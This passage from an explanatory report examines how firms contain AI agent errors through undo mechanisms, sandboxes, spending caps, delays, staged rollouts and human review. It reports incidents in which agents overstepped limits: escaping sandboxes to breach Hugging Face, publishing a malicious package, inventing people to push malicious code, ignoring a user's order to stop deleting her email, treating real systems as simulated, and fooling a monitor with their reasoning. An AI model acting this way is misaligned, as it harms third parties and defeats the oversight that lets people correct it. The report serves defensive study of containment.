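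Published tests do little to fill this gap. SagaLLM's test problems had no real bookings to cancel. Sah and colleagues list a fault during compensation as one of five kinds of failure, but their experiments cover only faults before, during and just after the original action.

The support firm can run its own drill with dummy accounts. An engineer stops the task after each step in turn, lets the compensations run, and compares the result with the starting state. The engineer should also interrupt a compensation halfway and run it again, to check that a crash during recovery can't reverse the same refund twice.

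A drill on dummy accounts won't show what other people do while the task is half finished. Chang and Geng accept that a saga gives up some isolation, so others can see and act on its intermediate results. If the warehouse prints a shipping label after step one but before the firm restores the old address, the parcel will go to the wrong J. Patel even though every compensation works.

### Does an undo make agents less careful?

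The flight-cancellation experiment provides some evidence that agents act more readily when they know an action is reversible. The 13 older agents did so, often without mentioning their doubts. Acting more readily isn't necessarily a fault, since a working undo reduces the expected loss. But an error is harder to notice when the agent hasn't mentioned its doubts, and the recovery window may close before anyone notices it.

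A good undo mechanism is worth having even if it leads to some extra errors. If it recovers 90% of each loss, the firm is better off unless errors become ten times as common, but if it recovers only half, the benefit disappears once errors double.

The greater danger is that an agent relies on an undo that doesn't exist. Both programming agents did this in the reconstructed incident where a placeholder passed the safety check.

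These experiments tested agents but not the people who supervise them. A reviewer who knows that deleted accounts can be recovered for 30 days may reasonably spend less time on each deletion, but the same habit would be harmful if it spread to emails. The support firm could test whether it spreads by telling half of its reviewers about the recovery period, planting a few wrong deletions and wrong emails among the requests, and comparing how many of each the two groups catch.

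The firm can also leave the undo out of the agent's instructions and account for it only in the rules for which actions need approval. The agent may then ask a few unnecessary questions, but it can't use the undo as a reason to skip a check.

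## What does a sandbox contain, and what gets out?

A sandbox limits what an agent's actions can reach, so a mistake may never touch a real system, whereas an undo mechanism repairs a real system after the agent has damaged it. If the support agent ruins a scratch copy of the customer database, an engineer deletes the copy and makes another.

### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox can limit which files, network addresses and accounts an agent can reach. It can also limit how much processor time, memory and storage the agent uses, so that an agent stuck in a loop doesn't slow down everyone else's work.

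OpenAI's agent Codex works freely inside its sandbox and needs approval only to act outside it. *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, explains that the operating system enforces the limits and that they also apply to any program the agent starts. Otherwise, an agent that couldn't delete a file itself could run another program to delete it. OpenAI argues that this gives users a clearer reason to trust the agent, because they rely on enforced limits and not just on its intentions.

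OpenAI (2026) describes the Codex settings it uses for its own staff. Codex can contact sites on an approved list, can't contact certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Its web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of the live sites. OpenAI also logs which network requests the sandbox allows and blocks, and staff can't override the central rules.

The support firm could use similar limits. Its agent might read open tickets and help articles, write drafts in its own folder, and contact only the order database, using a token that lets it look up orders but not change them.

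### Copies, simulations and dry runs

Suppose the head of support wants the agent to reformat 400 postal addresses. The firm can test this in an isolated copy of the database, in a simulated environment, or as a dry run, which lists the effects of an action without carrying it out.

| Method | What the agent works on | What the trial can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy | A copy of the real customer records | Changes that other people make to the original in the meantime |
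| Simulated environment | Invented customers and imitation courier and payment services | Oddities in real records and real services |
| Dry run | The real records, which it reads but doesn't change | Effects that the program can't foresee, such as an automatic email to each customer whose address changes |

An isolated copy protects the original from damage, but it gives customer data a second place to leak from. Filling the copy with invented data avoids this problem. A dry run shows exactly which records would change, but the list goes out of date. If the agent produces it at 9 a.m. and an engineer approves it at 4 p.m., some customers may have moved house in between. The firm should apply the approved list and skip any record that has changed since the agent produced it.

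None of these methods copies the outside world. If a test version of the refund program still has the firm's live payment key, a test refund sends real money.

### The release decision

A sandbox is useful only if some of its results eventually leave it. The high-stakes decision then comes when the firm releases those results. Suppose the agent rewrites the program that calculates refunds and forgets to subtract discount vouchers, so the new version overpays by £10 on 30% of refunds. The change goes through five steps:

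1. The agent edits an isolated copy of the code. An engineer can discard the copy at no cost.
2. The agent tests the program on invented orders. A mistake is still free, as long as the test can't reach the real payment company.
3. The agent sends the change to its own branch on the shared server. Anyone with access can delete the branch, but if the code contained a password, somebody may already have copied it.
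4. An engineer reviews the change and merges it into the main branch. Another edit can reverse the merge, although colleagues may have built on it by then.
5. The firm deploys the main branch to the live service, and the program starts paying customers.

Errors become expensive at step five. At 1,000 refunds a day, the firm overpays £3,000 a day. Engineers can reinstall the old program within minutes of finding the fault, but if they take two days to find it, the firm has already overpaid £6,000 and has to ask customers to return it. At firms where merging triggers deployment automatically, the merge is a person's last chance to stop the error cheaply.

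Similarly, Anthropic's auto mode by default lets the agent push code to the session's working branch but blocks it from pushing directly to the main branch or deploying to production.

The sandbox lets an engineer review one finished change instead of the hundreds of commands that produced it. This saves attention, but more depends on that one review. If a careful review costs £60 and would catch the £6,000 error, it is worth doing whenever the chance of such an error is above 1%.

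### When the boundary is misconfigured

Some of the best evidence on how sandboxes fail comes from cybersecurity evaluations, in which researchers ask a model to break into a practice system to test its abilities. They often switch off safeguards that the model's public version has. An ordinary firm doesn't ask its support agent to attack anything, so these evaluations show how containment can fail, but not how often it would fail at such a firm.

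Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests.

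In the incident with the most serious impact, a model reached a database that held several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

None of this required a model to bypass the sandbox's restrictions. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every internet connection before the tests, or monitoring during them, would have helped reveal the problem. The support firm can do a basic check before each run by trying to open an outside website from inside the sandbox.

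In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the July review had missed because its search left out the set of records containing it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, mostly automatically, and found no others of similar severity. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations.

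### When access is left inside

A correctly configured sandbox can still contain a way out. In the PocketOS case, the way out was a powerful token on the user's machine. At OpenAI, it was a service that let agents install software packages.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the company's test sandboxes had no internet access, but agents inside them could use this package service, which was online. The agents exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet and to exchange messages with one another, although they were supposed to work separately. In July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for its internal messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI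 says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI had tested this sandbox, but the agents found flaws nobody knew about. The company is now adding controls so that compromising one service should not be enough to give an agent access to the internet or other internal networks.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise. AISI deliberately left the internet connection on so that agents could download tools and the test would resemble a real attack. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI stresses that no agent escaped the sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems.

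In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to argue for it. The project's human maintainer refused to merge the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. The malicious package in Anthropic's tests did more damage partly because it needed no such approval and took effect on other people's systems as soon as they installed it.

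How long these actions went unnoticed varied widely. The agents' activity in AISI's tests began on 25 July, and AISI stopped the tests on 28 July, within an hour of a security alert. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. At OpenAI, an agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and one internal team observed such access that month. Security staff rebuilt the package service in early July without knowing the full significance of what the agents were doing. Agents were back online by 8 July, and OpenAI didn't detect the wider activity until 19 July.

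Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them, but it relies on OpenAI's own technical report. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so their review can't confirm or correct OpenAI's account of the warnings in May.

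OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It had such monitors at the time but wasn't running them on these tests. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### When an agent treats a real system as simulated

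In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents largely to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too strong. Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. But when Anthropic showed each piece of evidence to separate copies of the model without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to think it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue with its task.

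The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the system was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, an older model, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. Clearly stating what is off limits may therefore help with some models.

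An internal research model stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real. This looked encouraging in July, but when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped in only about one replay in twenty.

A model's claim that its surroundings are fake can also mislead the system monitoring the model. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

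Ordinary work has a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic's list of mistakes that auto mode should catch includes an agent assuming that a shared resource is reserved for testing. At the support firm, engineers might set up a database called "customers-test" and later start using it for the real newsletter. An agent that trusts the name could delete the mailing list. Giving the agent a token that works only on test systems is safer than relying on it to tell test systems from real ones.

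### Does good behaviour in a sandbox predict good behaviour outside?

The support firm might run its agent on a copy of the database for a month, find no serious errors, and conclude that it can safely connect the agent to the real database. That conclusion is reasonable for some errors. A program that fails to subtract vouchers will make the same mistake on invented orders as on real ones, provided some of the invented orders include vouchers.

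The trial is weaker evidence about whether the agent will respect limits, because an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. A sandbox can reveal a lot about who runs it. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent in one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though AISI had taken steps to prevent this.

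An agent that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is, while one that treats simulations as harmless may look more dangerous. Anthropic encountered the second problem when it built a simulation of its incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had correctly indicated that the situation was at least partly fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. These percentages therefore can't be used to estimate what the models would do on real systems, but Anthropic can't dismiss them either, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification when it attacked real systems.

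Low rates are just as hard to interpret. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the Hugging Face attack in a simplified simulation, but the company's earlier pre-release tests gave no warning of the real incidents. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That is good news for ChatGPT users, but it also means that a result from one set-up may reveal little about another.

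Later reviews of the AISI incident weaken the explanation that the model thought it was in a test. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises findings that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. When AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its targets were real people with no connection to the exercise, the model often acknowledged the harm and continued. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Replays are still tests, and these began from a situation Mythos 5 had created, but the gap is large enough to be a good reason for choosing a different model.

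A defender of sandboxes can reply that containment doesn't require predicting what a model will do. A support agent without access to the customer list can't email it to anyone, whether or not the agent has recognised a test. AISI argues in its report that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. Anthropic likewise believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

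This reply is convincing for the Anthropic and AISI incidents, where the way out was an open connection, but less so for OpenAI's, where the agents got through a barrier the company had tested. So a firm should also ask what an agent could reach if the sandbox failed, and keep real customer data and live passwords out of the sandbox where possible. Keeping them out protects the firm more than it protects outsiders, since, as Anthropic points out, a capable agent can be a substantial threat even when its environment contains nothing sensitive.

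### What each permission costs

The reply also gets weaker as the agent's access grows, and most useful work requires some access. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. OpenAI and AISI had both opened their sandboxes partly to let agents download software.

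Suppose the support agent starts with permission only to write drafts. Over the next few months it gains access to order records, then to the courier's website, then to a tool for reading PDFs. Each request is reasonable. But if each permission has an independent 1% chance of creating a serious way out of the sandbox, ten permissions have an almost 10% chance of creating at least one.

Permissions can also be more dangerous together than apart. An agent that can read customer records and contact the courier can send the courier the wrong customer's details, or every customer's. It couldn't send the records anywhere without network access, and it would have little to disclose if it couldn't read them. Ten permissions make 45 pairs, so whoever approves the tenth has to consider it alongside the other nine.

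The firm can often grant narrower access than the agent requests. Engineers can load approved software into the sandbox before a run, so the agent doesn't need a connection to download it. The courier may offer a test account. OpenAI's Codex documentation recommends adding a rule for a particular command rather than broadly increasing access. These measures take time to set up, and when the agent needs something nobody anticipated, it has to stop and wait. A busy engineer may be tempted to give it full access instead, which in Codex removes both file and network limits.

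Some permissions can't be narrowed enough to make errors low-stakes. A customer support agent, for example, has to send email. The firm can restrict the agent to the address on each ticket, but every reply still leaves the sandbox and can't be recalled.

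## What do rate limits, delays and staged rollouts achieve?

The support agent has to send emails and pay refunds outside its sandbox, but the firm can still control how fast the agent acts and when its actions take effect. Rate limits, delays and staged rollouts give people time to catch an error while the damage is small, so they achieve little if nobody uses that time to look for errors.

### Capping the loss

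The support agent pays about 1,000 refunds a day, each worth up to £40. If a fault makes it pay one refund every second, the firm could lose almost £3.5 million in a day. A cap of 1,200 refunds in any 24 hours reduces this to £48,000. If the firm takes two days to find and stop the fault, it loses at most £96,000, even if every refund is wrong. The cap sets the maximum number of decisions per day in the exposure formula, so the firm can calculate its maximum loss without knowing how accurate the proxy is.

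A cap that applies to any 24-hour period limits losses more tightly than one that resets at midnight. With a midnight reset, a two-day fault that starts at noon can use up three days' allowances and cost £144,000.

The firm can't set the cap far below demand from honest customers. A cap of 500 would more than halve the worst loss, but on an ordinary day half the customers would have to wait. Even 1,200 would be too low after the firm ships a faulty batch of kettles, so the agent should pass any excess requests to staff instead of refusing them.

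In 2026, payment companies began to offer similar caps for agents that shop or pay bills. In June, Visa connected its payment network to ChatGPT, so a customer can ask the chatbot to find and buy headphones for under $150, for example. Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026) reports that the safeguards include spending limits, approval steps and approved merchants. Visa says the consumer or business sets the limits. Kawale's *Cashfree launches wallet that lets AI agents make payments for users* (2026) reports that users in India load a wallet and set a budget, and that for now their agents can use it only to pay bills.

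The Paypers' *Rain launches Agent Vaults for AI agent payments* describes a stricter arrangement. The owner loads a balance that the agent can't exceed. The payments company Rain then issues a virtual card for each purchase, with a fixed amount, merchant and expiry date. In Rain's example, a bakery owner loads $5,000, allows payments only to suppliers, and requires approval for purchases above $1,500. Payments of $640 and $800 go through automatically, while Rain holds a $2,400 equipment purchase for approval.

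These accounts come from product launches, so they are evidence that companies see a demand for caps, not that the caps work well. In the bakery example, the cap limits the owner's loss to $5,000 but doesn't prevent smaller mistakes. The agent could mistakenly pay a supplier $1,400 without approval, and could do so three times before the balance ran too low for a fourth payment.

A rate limit does not prevent harm that a single permitted action can cause. If the support firm restricted its agent to one email an hour, one email could still contain the whole customer list.

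Caps also add up when a firm runs many agents. The Paypers' *Oobit launches programmable corporate cards for AI agents* describes cards with a hard limit for each agent that can't be overridden. Twenty agents with £5,000 each can spend £100,000, and if agents can start further agents with their own cards, a limit per agent doesn't cap the total. Rain (2026) also lets businesses limit the number of active cards and the total spending across all their users. The support firm could do much the same by putting the cap on the bank account that pays all its refunds.

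### Slowing down a theft

A rate limit can protect a very large secret, such as an AI model's weights (a trained model's numerical parameters). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits, introduced in 2025, on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the company's model weights. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards, and nobody could recall the copy. The weights are so large that a slow connection gives security systems time to notice unusual traffic and block it.

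For example, copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second. Copying a 50-megabyte customer list takes only 40 seconds even at the slower speed, so the support firm can't protect its list by limiting transfer speed.

In 2025, Anthropic called these limits preliminary and experimental. It expected to lower them gradually until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being noticed. It said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

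### Stopping automatically

A faulty agent under a rate limit keeps making the same error at the highest rate allowed, whereas an automatic stop halts it after repeated signs of trouble. For example, Claude Code's auto mode hands control to the user after the agent's actions are repeatedly blocked.

The choice of halting rule affects how quickly a fault is caught. Suppose a program normally flags 2% of refunds as unusual, for example because the order is more than a year old. The firm could halt the agent after five flagged refunds in a row, which would almost never happen by chance. If a fault raises the share of flagged refunds to 80%, this rule stops the agent after about ten refunds on average. If the fault raises the share only to 20%, the rule takes about 3,900 refunds on average, or nearly four days' work.

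A better rule for the weaker fault is to halt the agent when ten of the last hundred refunds have been flagged. This rule halts the agent about fifty refunds after the fault begins. At the normal flag rate of 2%, a given set of a hundred refunds has ten or more flags only about three times in 100,000. Neither rule detects a fault that makes wrong refunds look normal.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had a limit but hadn't connected it to anything that would stop trading. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

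Knight had updated the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The update reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. When orders with that setting arrived, the eighth server ran the old function. It should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disabled its count of completed trades, and nobody had retested the function.

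The server therefore kept trading, and in about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't linked to any automatic control, and the positions reached over 3,000 times that size. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't show the limits, gave no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

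If Knight had blocked new orders at $2 million, it would have lost a tiny fraction of what it did, even allowing for orders already on their way. It had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but these didn't cover the program that failed.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider whether other systems could send bad orders. Such a fix prevents one known fault, whereas a limit on the firm's total position would have limited the losses whatever the cause.

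### Holding an action before it takes effect

A delay moves the commit point later, so people can cancel an action instead of trying to undo it. This works even for emails, which the support firm can delete before they go out.

If the agent sends 2,000 emails over a ten-hour day and the firm holds each for 30 minutes, about 100 are waiting at any moment. That is too many for one person to read, but the hold is still useful when many errors share a cause. Suppose a fault attaches another customer's order history to every reply. If an automatic check or a colleague notices within 30 minutes, the firm can cancel the whole queue before the first bad email leaves. Without the hold, up to 100 customers would already have somebody else's data. Staff can also read only the riskiest emails during the hold, such as those with attachments. If there are 40 of these a day and each takes two minutes to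 check, that is 80 minutes of work.

Hospital records give some idea of how often people cancel a decision soon after making it. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* counts 21.4 million orders for medicines, tests and other care in 2018. Clinicians cancelled 385,965 of them (1.8%) within 30 minutes. The rate was 4.7% for medicine orders and 0.8% for the rest.

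Many of these cancellations weren't corrections of errors. The clearest errors are the 11,537 wrong-patient orders, about one in every 1,900 orders, which a clinician cancelled and then placed again for a different patient. *Secure Messaging Use and Wrong-Patient Ordering Errors Among Inpatient Clinicians* describes a stricter way to count these errors, in which the clinician must cancel the order within ten minutes and place the new one within the next ten. Two American health bodies have endorsed this stricter measure.

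These figures suggest that a short window lets people catch real mistakes. They don't show what share of all mistakes is caught, because they leave out mistakes nobody noticed. Some of the orders may also have taken effect before the clinicians cancelled them. The clinicians had placed the orders themselves, whereas an agent's email has no human author who might remember something a minute later. The support firm should therefore expect fewer spontaneous corrections, and needs to assign a person or a program to check emails during the window.

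Banks also delay suspicious payments so they can investigate them. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* proposed letting banks hold these payments for a further 72 hours. The rules came into force on 30 October 2024, according to EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 Gives Banks More Time* (2024).

Singapore's largest bank, DBS, introduced a more automatic delay in March 2026. CNA's *DBS to impose 12-hour cooling period for raising daily transfer limits* explains that customers must wait 12 hours before they can pay a new recipient or exceed their existing limits. The bank alerts them during the wait so that they can report a request they didn't make. Transfers to existing recipients within the usual limits go through as before, so most honest customers rarely have to wait.

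DBS also imposes the 12-hour wait on changes to a customer's contact details, which makes it harder for an intruder to redirect the alerts before moving the money. The support firm needs a similar precaution, since a hold offers little protection if the agent can shorten it or change who receives the warnings.

A delay doesn't help much if the person who could cancel believes the action is right. ERR News' *Estonia allows banks to suspend suspicious payments to combat internet fraud* quotes a banking official who expects some customers to dislike the country's new holds, because people are generally convinced they want to make the payment. For a hold to help, the bank has to tell the customer something they don't know. Similarly, if the support agent is asked to reread its email after 30 minutes, it will probably give the same answer unless it also receives new information, such as a report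 that the attachment names a different customer.

Waiting can also do harm. In a New Zealand case described in the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Fraud check delays well worth the inconvenience, says Banking Ombudsman* (2026), a bank refused to send a customer's $500,000 for a gold purchase while it checked for fraud. He later said the exchange rate had moved and the gold had cost him more. The scheme found the bank was entitled to wait, though the customer accepted $1,500 for the way the bank had explained the delays.

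Suppose such a delay costs an honest customer 1% of the payment, or $5,000, and prevents half of the frauds, each of which would cost the full $500,000. The delay is worthwhile if more than about 2% of the held payments are fraudulent. Holding every large payment would probably do more harm than good, but holding only suspicious payments could easily be worthwhile.

The support firm faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Few customers mind if a refund confirmation arrives half an hour late. But if a customer asks to stop a parcel that leaves the warehouse in ten minutes, holding the agent's message to the warehouse means the parcel will ship.

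### How many cases a first stage needs

A staged rollout limits the harm from a bad change by limiting how many people it affects. If a firm applies a new refund policy to 5% of customers, a fault in the policy costs about a twentieth as much per day as it would at full scale. To widen the rollout with any confidence, the firm has to know how many cases it should first see without a failure.

Let f be the probability that a case fails. If cases are independent, the probability that n cases all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the firm needs this probability to be 0.05:

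(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 ÷ f

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small f, ln(1 − f) is about −f. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 cases.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also works in reverse. If a complication hasn't happened in n operations, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can conclude only that fewer than about 15% of pages have one.

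At 1,000 refunds a day, the support firm would have to wait this long:

| Failure rate | Cases needed | With 5% of refunds in the first stage | With all refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days | Under a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600 days | 30 days |

Few firms would wait 60 days. If this one runs the first stage for a week, it sees 350 refunds and has only a 30% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases. It will then probably widen the rollout and get about one such failure every day. As with random audits, the firm needs more cases if staff miss some failures, and twice as many if they recognise only half.

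A change that makes an existing error more common is harder to detect than one that causes a new kind of error, because a single wrong refund could also have happened under the old policy. The firm has to compare error rates under the old and new policies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300 refunds under each policy, and detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% with the same probability takes about 160,000 under each.

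The first stage of a rollout can miss slow harms, however many cases it includes. Suppose the new policy lets customers keep faulty goods worth less than £15 when they get a refund. Dishonest customers may take a month to discover this and start claiming for goods that work. A one-week trial would show no increase in claims, even with a million customers. The first stage therefore has to last long enough for the harm to appear and for somebody to notice it.

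The first group also has to resemble the rest. Employees are convenient early users because they report problems quickly, but they may never place an order in a foreign currency. Choosing customers at random avoids this bias, though it can't ensure that rare cases turn up. Knight had also installed its new code in stages, a few servers at a time from 27 July 2012. But the trading programme it was written for didn't start until 1 August, so the code met none of the orders that later triggered the fault during those stages.

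A firm can learn more from a small trial if it measures how likely each case was to fail, not just whether it failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each of a set of test questions. A question with a 1% chance of a harmful answer usually gets a safe one, so an ordinary test would usually miss the risk. The paper used the ten questions with the highest probabilities to fit a line for how the highest probability rose with the number of questions, then extended the line to larger numbers of questions.

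One study used 900 questions to predict the worst one among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts on dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to widen a rollout, but an error of a factor of ten could mean more than one failure a day instead of one a week. The forecasts of the worst question were also too low about a third of the time. The method assumes that the test questions are typical of real use, so it can't predict the effect of a request that nobody thought to include.

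A staged rollout reveals a fault only after it has affected someone. That is acceptable if the fault is a mistaken £40 refund, but not if an agent deletes the firm's only copy of its records.

### CrowdStrike's update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's figure of about 8.5 million affected devices, under 1% of all Windows machines, and reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

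CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of its main software in stages, first to employees and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike didn't stage the smaller updates, designed for speed, that help the software recognise new threats. The faulty update was one of these. CrowdStrike had released four others of the same type in March and April, and all had worked.

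Those four successes were weak evidence. Even a random sample of four successes would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, and these weren't random. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), this type of update had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied values for only 20. The automated tests and the earlier updates all accepted any value in the last field, so the software never read it. The July update required a particular value, so the software read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

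A first stage would almost certainly have caught this fault, because the fault didn't take long to appear or affect only a rare kind of customer. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 10,000 varied machines and waited an hour, it would have seen mass crashes while more than 99.8% of the affected devices were still working. After the incident, it began releasing these updates to successively larger groups, with time between them to collect data, and let customers choose when and where to install them. It also added tests that require a particular value in every field.

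These stages leave customers who wait longer for an update exposed to new attacks for longer. CrowdStrike can limit this exposure by making the early stages short. An hour is enough to find a crash, but not a fault that slowly uses up a computer's memory.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it. Many that had already crashed kept restarting and crashing again. Recovery took far longer than withdrawing the update, and CrowdStrike didn't have about 99% of its Windows installations back online until 29 July.

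If CrowdStrike had sent the withdrawal through the same slow stages as an ordinary update, more machines would have crashed. But reversing a change quickly can also go wrong. While Knight's system was still trading, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then ran the faulty old function as well. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The support firm could let anyone on duty halt all refunds immediately, but test every repair, including a return to the old version, on a few refunds first.

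## Does splitting an action into steps help people catch the error?

Delays give people time to look for errors, and splitting an action into steps gives them set points at which to check. The agent prepares a change, shows it to a reviewer, and waits for approval before committing it. If the firm arranges this well, people can easily undo nearly every step, and they know which step is the commit point.

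### A bulk deletion in four steps

Suppose the head of support wants to delete the accounts of customers who haven't ordered anything for three years. The agent could do this with one database command. The firm splits the job instead:

1. The agent lists the accounts it proposes to delete, with each customer's last order date and any unspent credit.
2. Once the head of support approves the list, the agent hides those accounts. Customers can't log in, but their data remain.
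3. The firm waits 30 days.
4. A separate program erases the accounts that are still hidden.

The list and the wait catch different errors. If the head of support expects about 2,000 accounts and the list has 9,000, she knows something is wrong without reading the rows. Perhaps the agent overlooked orders placed by phone. If only fifty phone customers are on the list, she will probably miss them, but some of them may complain during the 30-day wait that they can't log in. The firm can cancel the job at any time before the fourth step, which is the commit point.

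The approval must cover the exact accounts that the program later erases. If the program repeats the search on day 30, it will also erase the accounts of customers who passed the three-year mark after the review, which nobody has checked. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend showing reviewers the actual tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of these change after approval.

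Software also has to enforce the order of the steps. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. The support firm should therefore give its agent a token that can list and hide accounts but can't erase them.

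### What repeated reviews could catch

If each review catches a share c of errors, it misses 1 − c. If n reviews are independent, they all miss an error with probability (1 − c)ⁿ, so together they catch

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

In Anthropic's test, the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% later on. Five independent reviews would catch about 61% of errors at the higher rate and about 23% at the lower one. The five-review figures are illustrative calculations, since each tester saw a dangerous command only once.

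Real reviews are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Suppose one error in five is fairly obvious and each review has an 85% chance of catching it, while nobody ever notices the other four. One review still catches 17% of errors on average, but five reviews catch only about 20%.

Reviewers also tire. If the catch rate falls steadily from 17% at the first review to 5% at the fifth, the five reviews together catch about 44% of errors. If splitting every task produces so many prompts that the rate is 5% throughout, five reviews together catch 23% and take five times the work of a single review that catches 17%. Some users respond to the prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its 290 reports to users who had let the agent act without asking.

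An earlier decision can also make people less careful about a later one. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then approved 66.8% of the oversteps they were asked about, while participants who set no rules and reviewed every action approved 40.3%. Overall, the participants who set rules blocked about a third fewer oversteps than those who didn't.

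Two decisions therefore stopped fewer oversteps than one. The comparison of approval rates was exploratory, and Yan recruited some of the group with rules later, without random assignment. But the formula predicts the opposite result. Perhaps people who had chosen "ask" felt they had already been careful.

The firm can make reviews more independent by giving each reviewer different evidence. In the bulk deletion, for example, the head of support checks a list, while customers notice whether they can log in. Having five people read the same list would add much less.

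### Why people reject more plans than prompts

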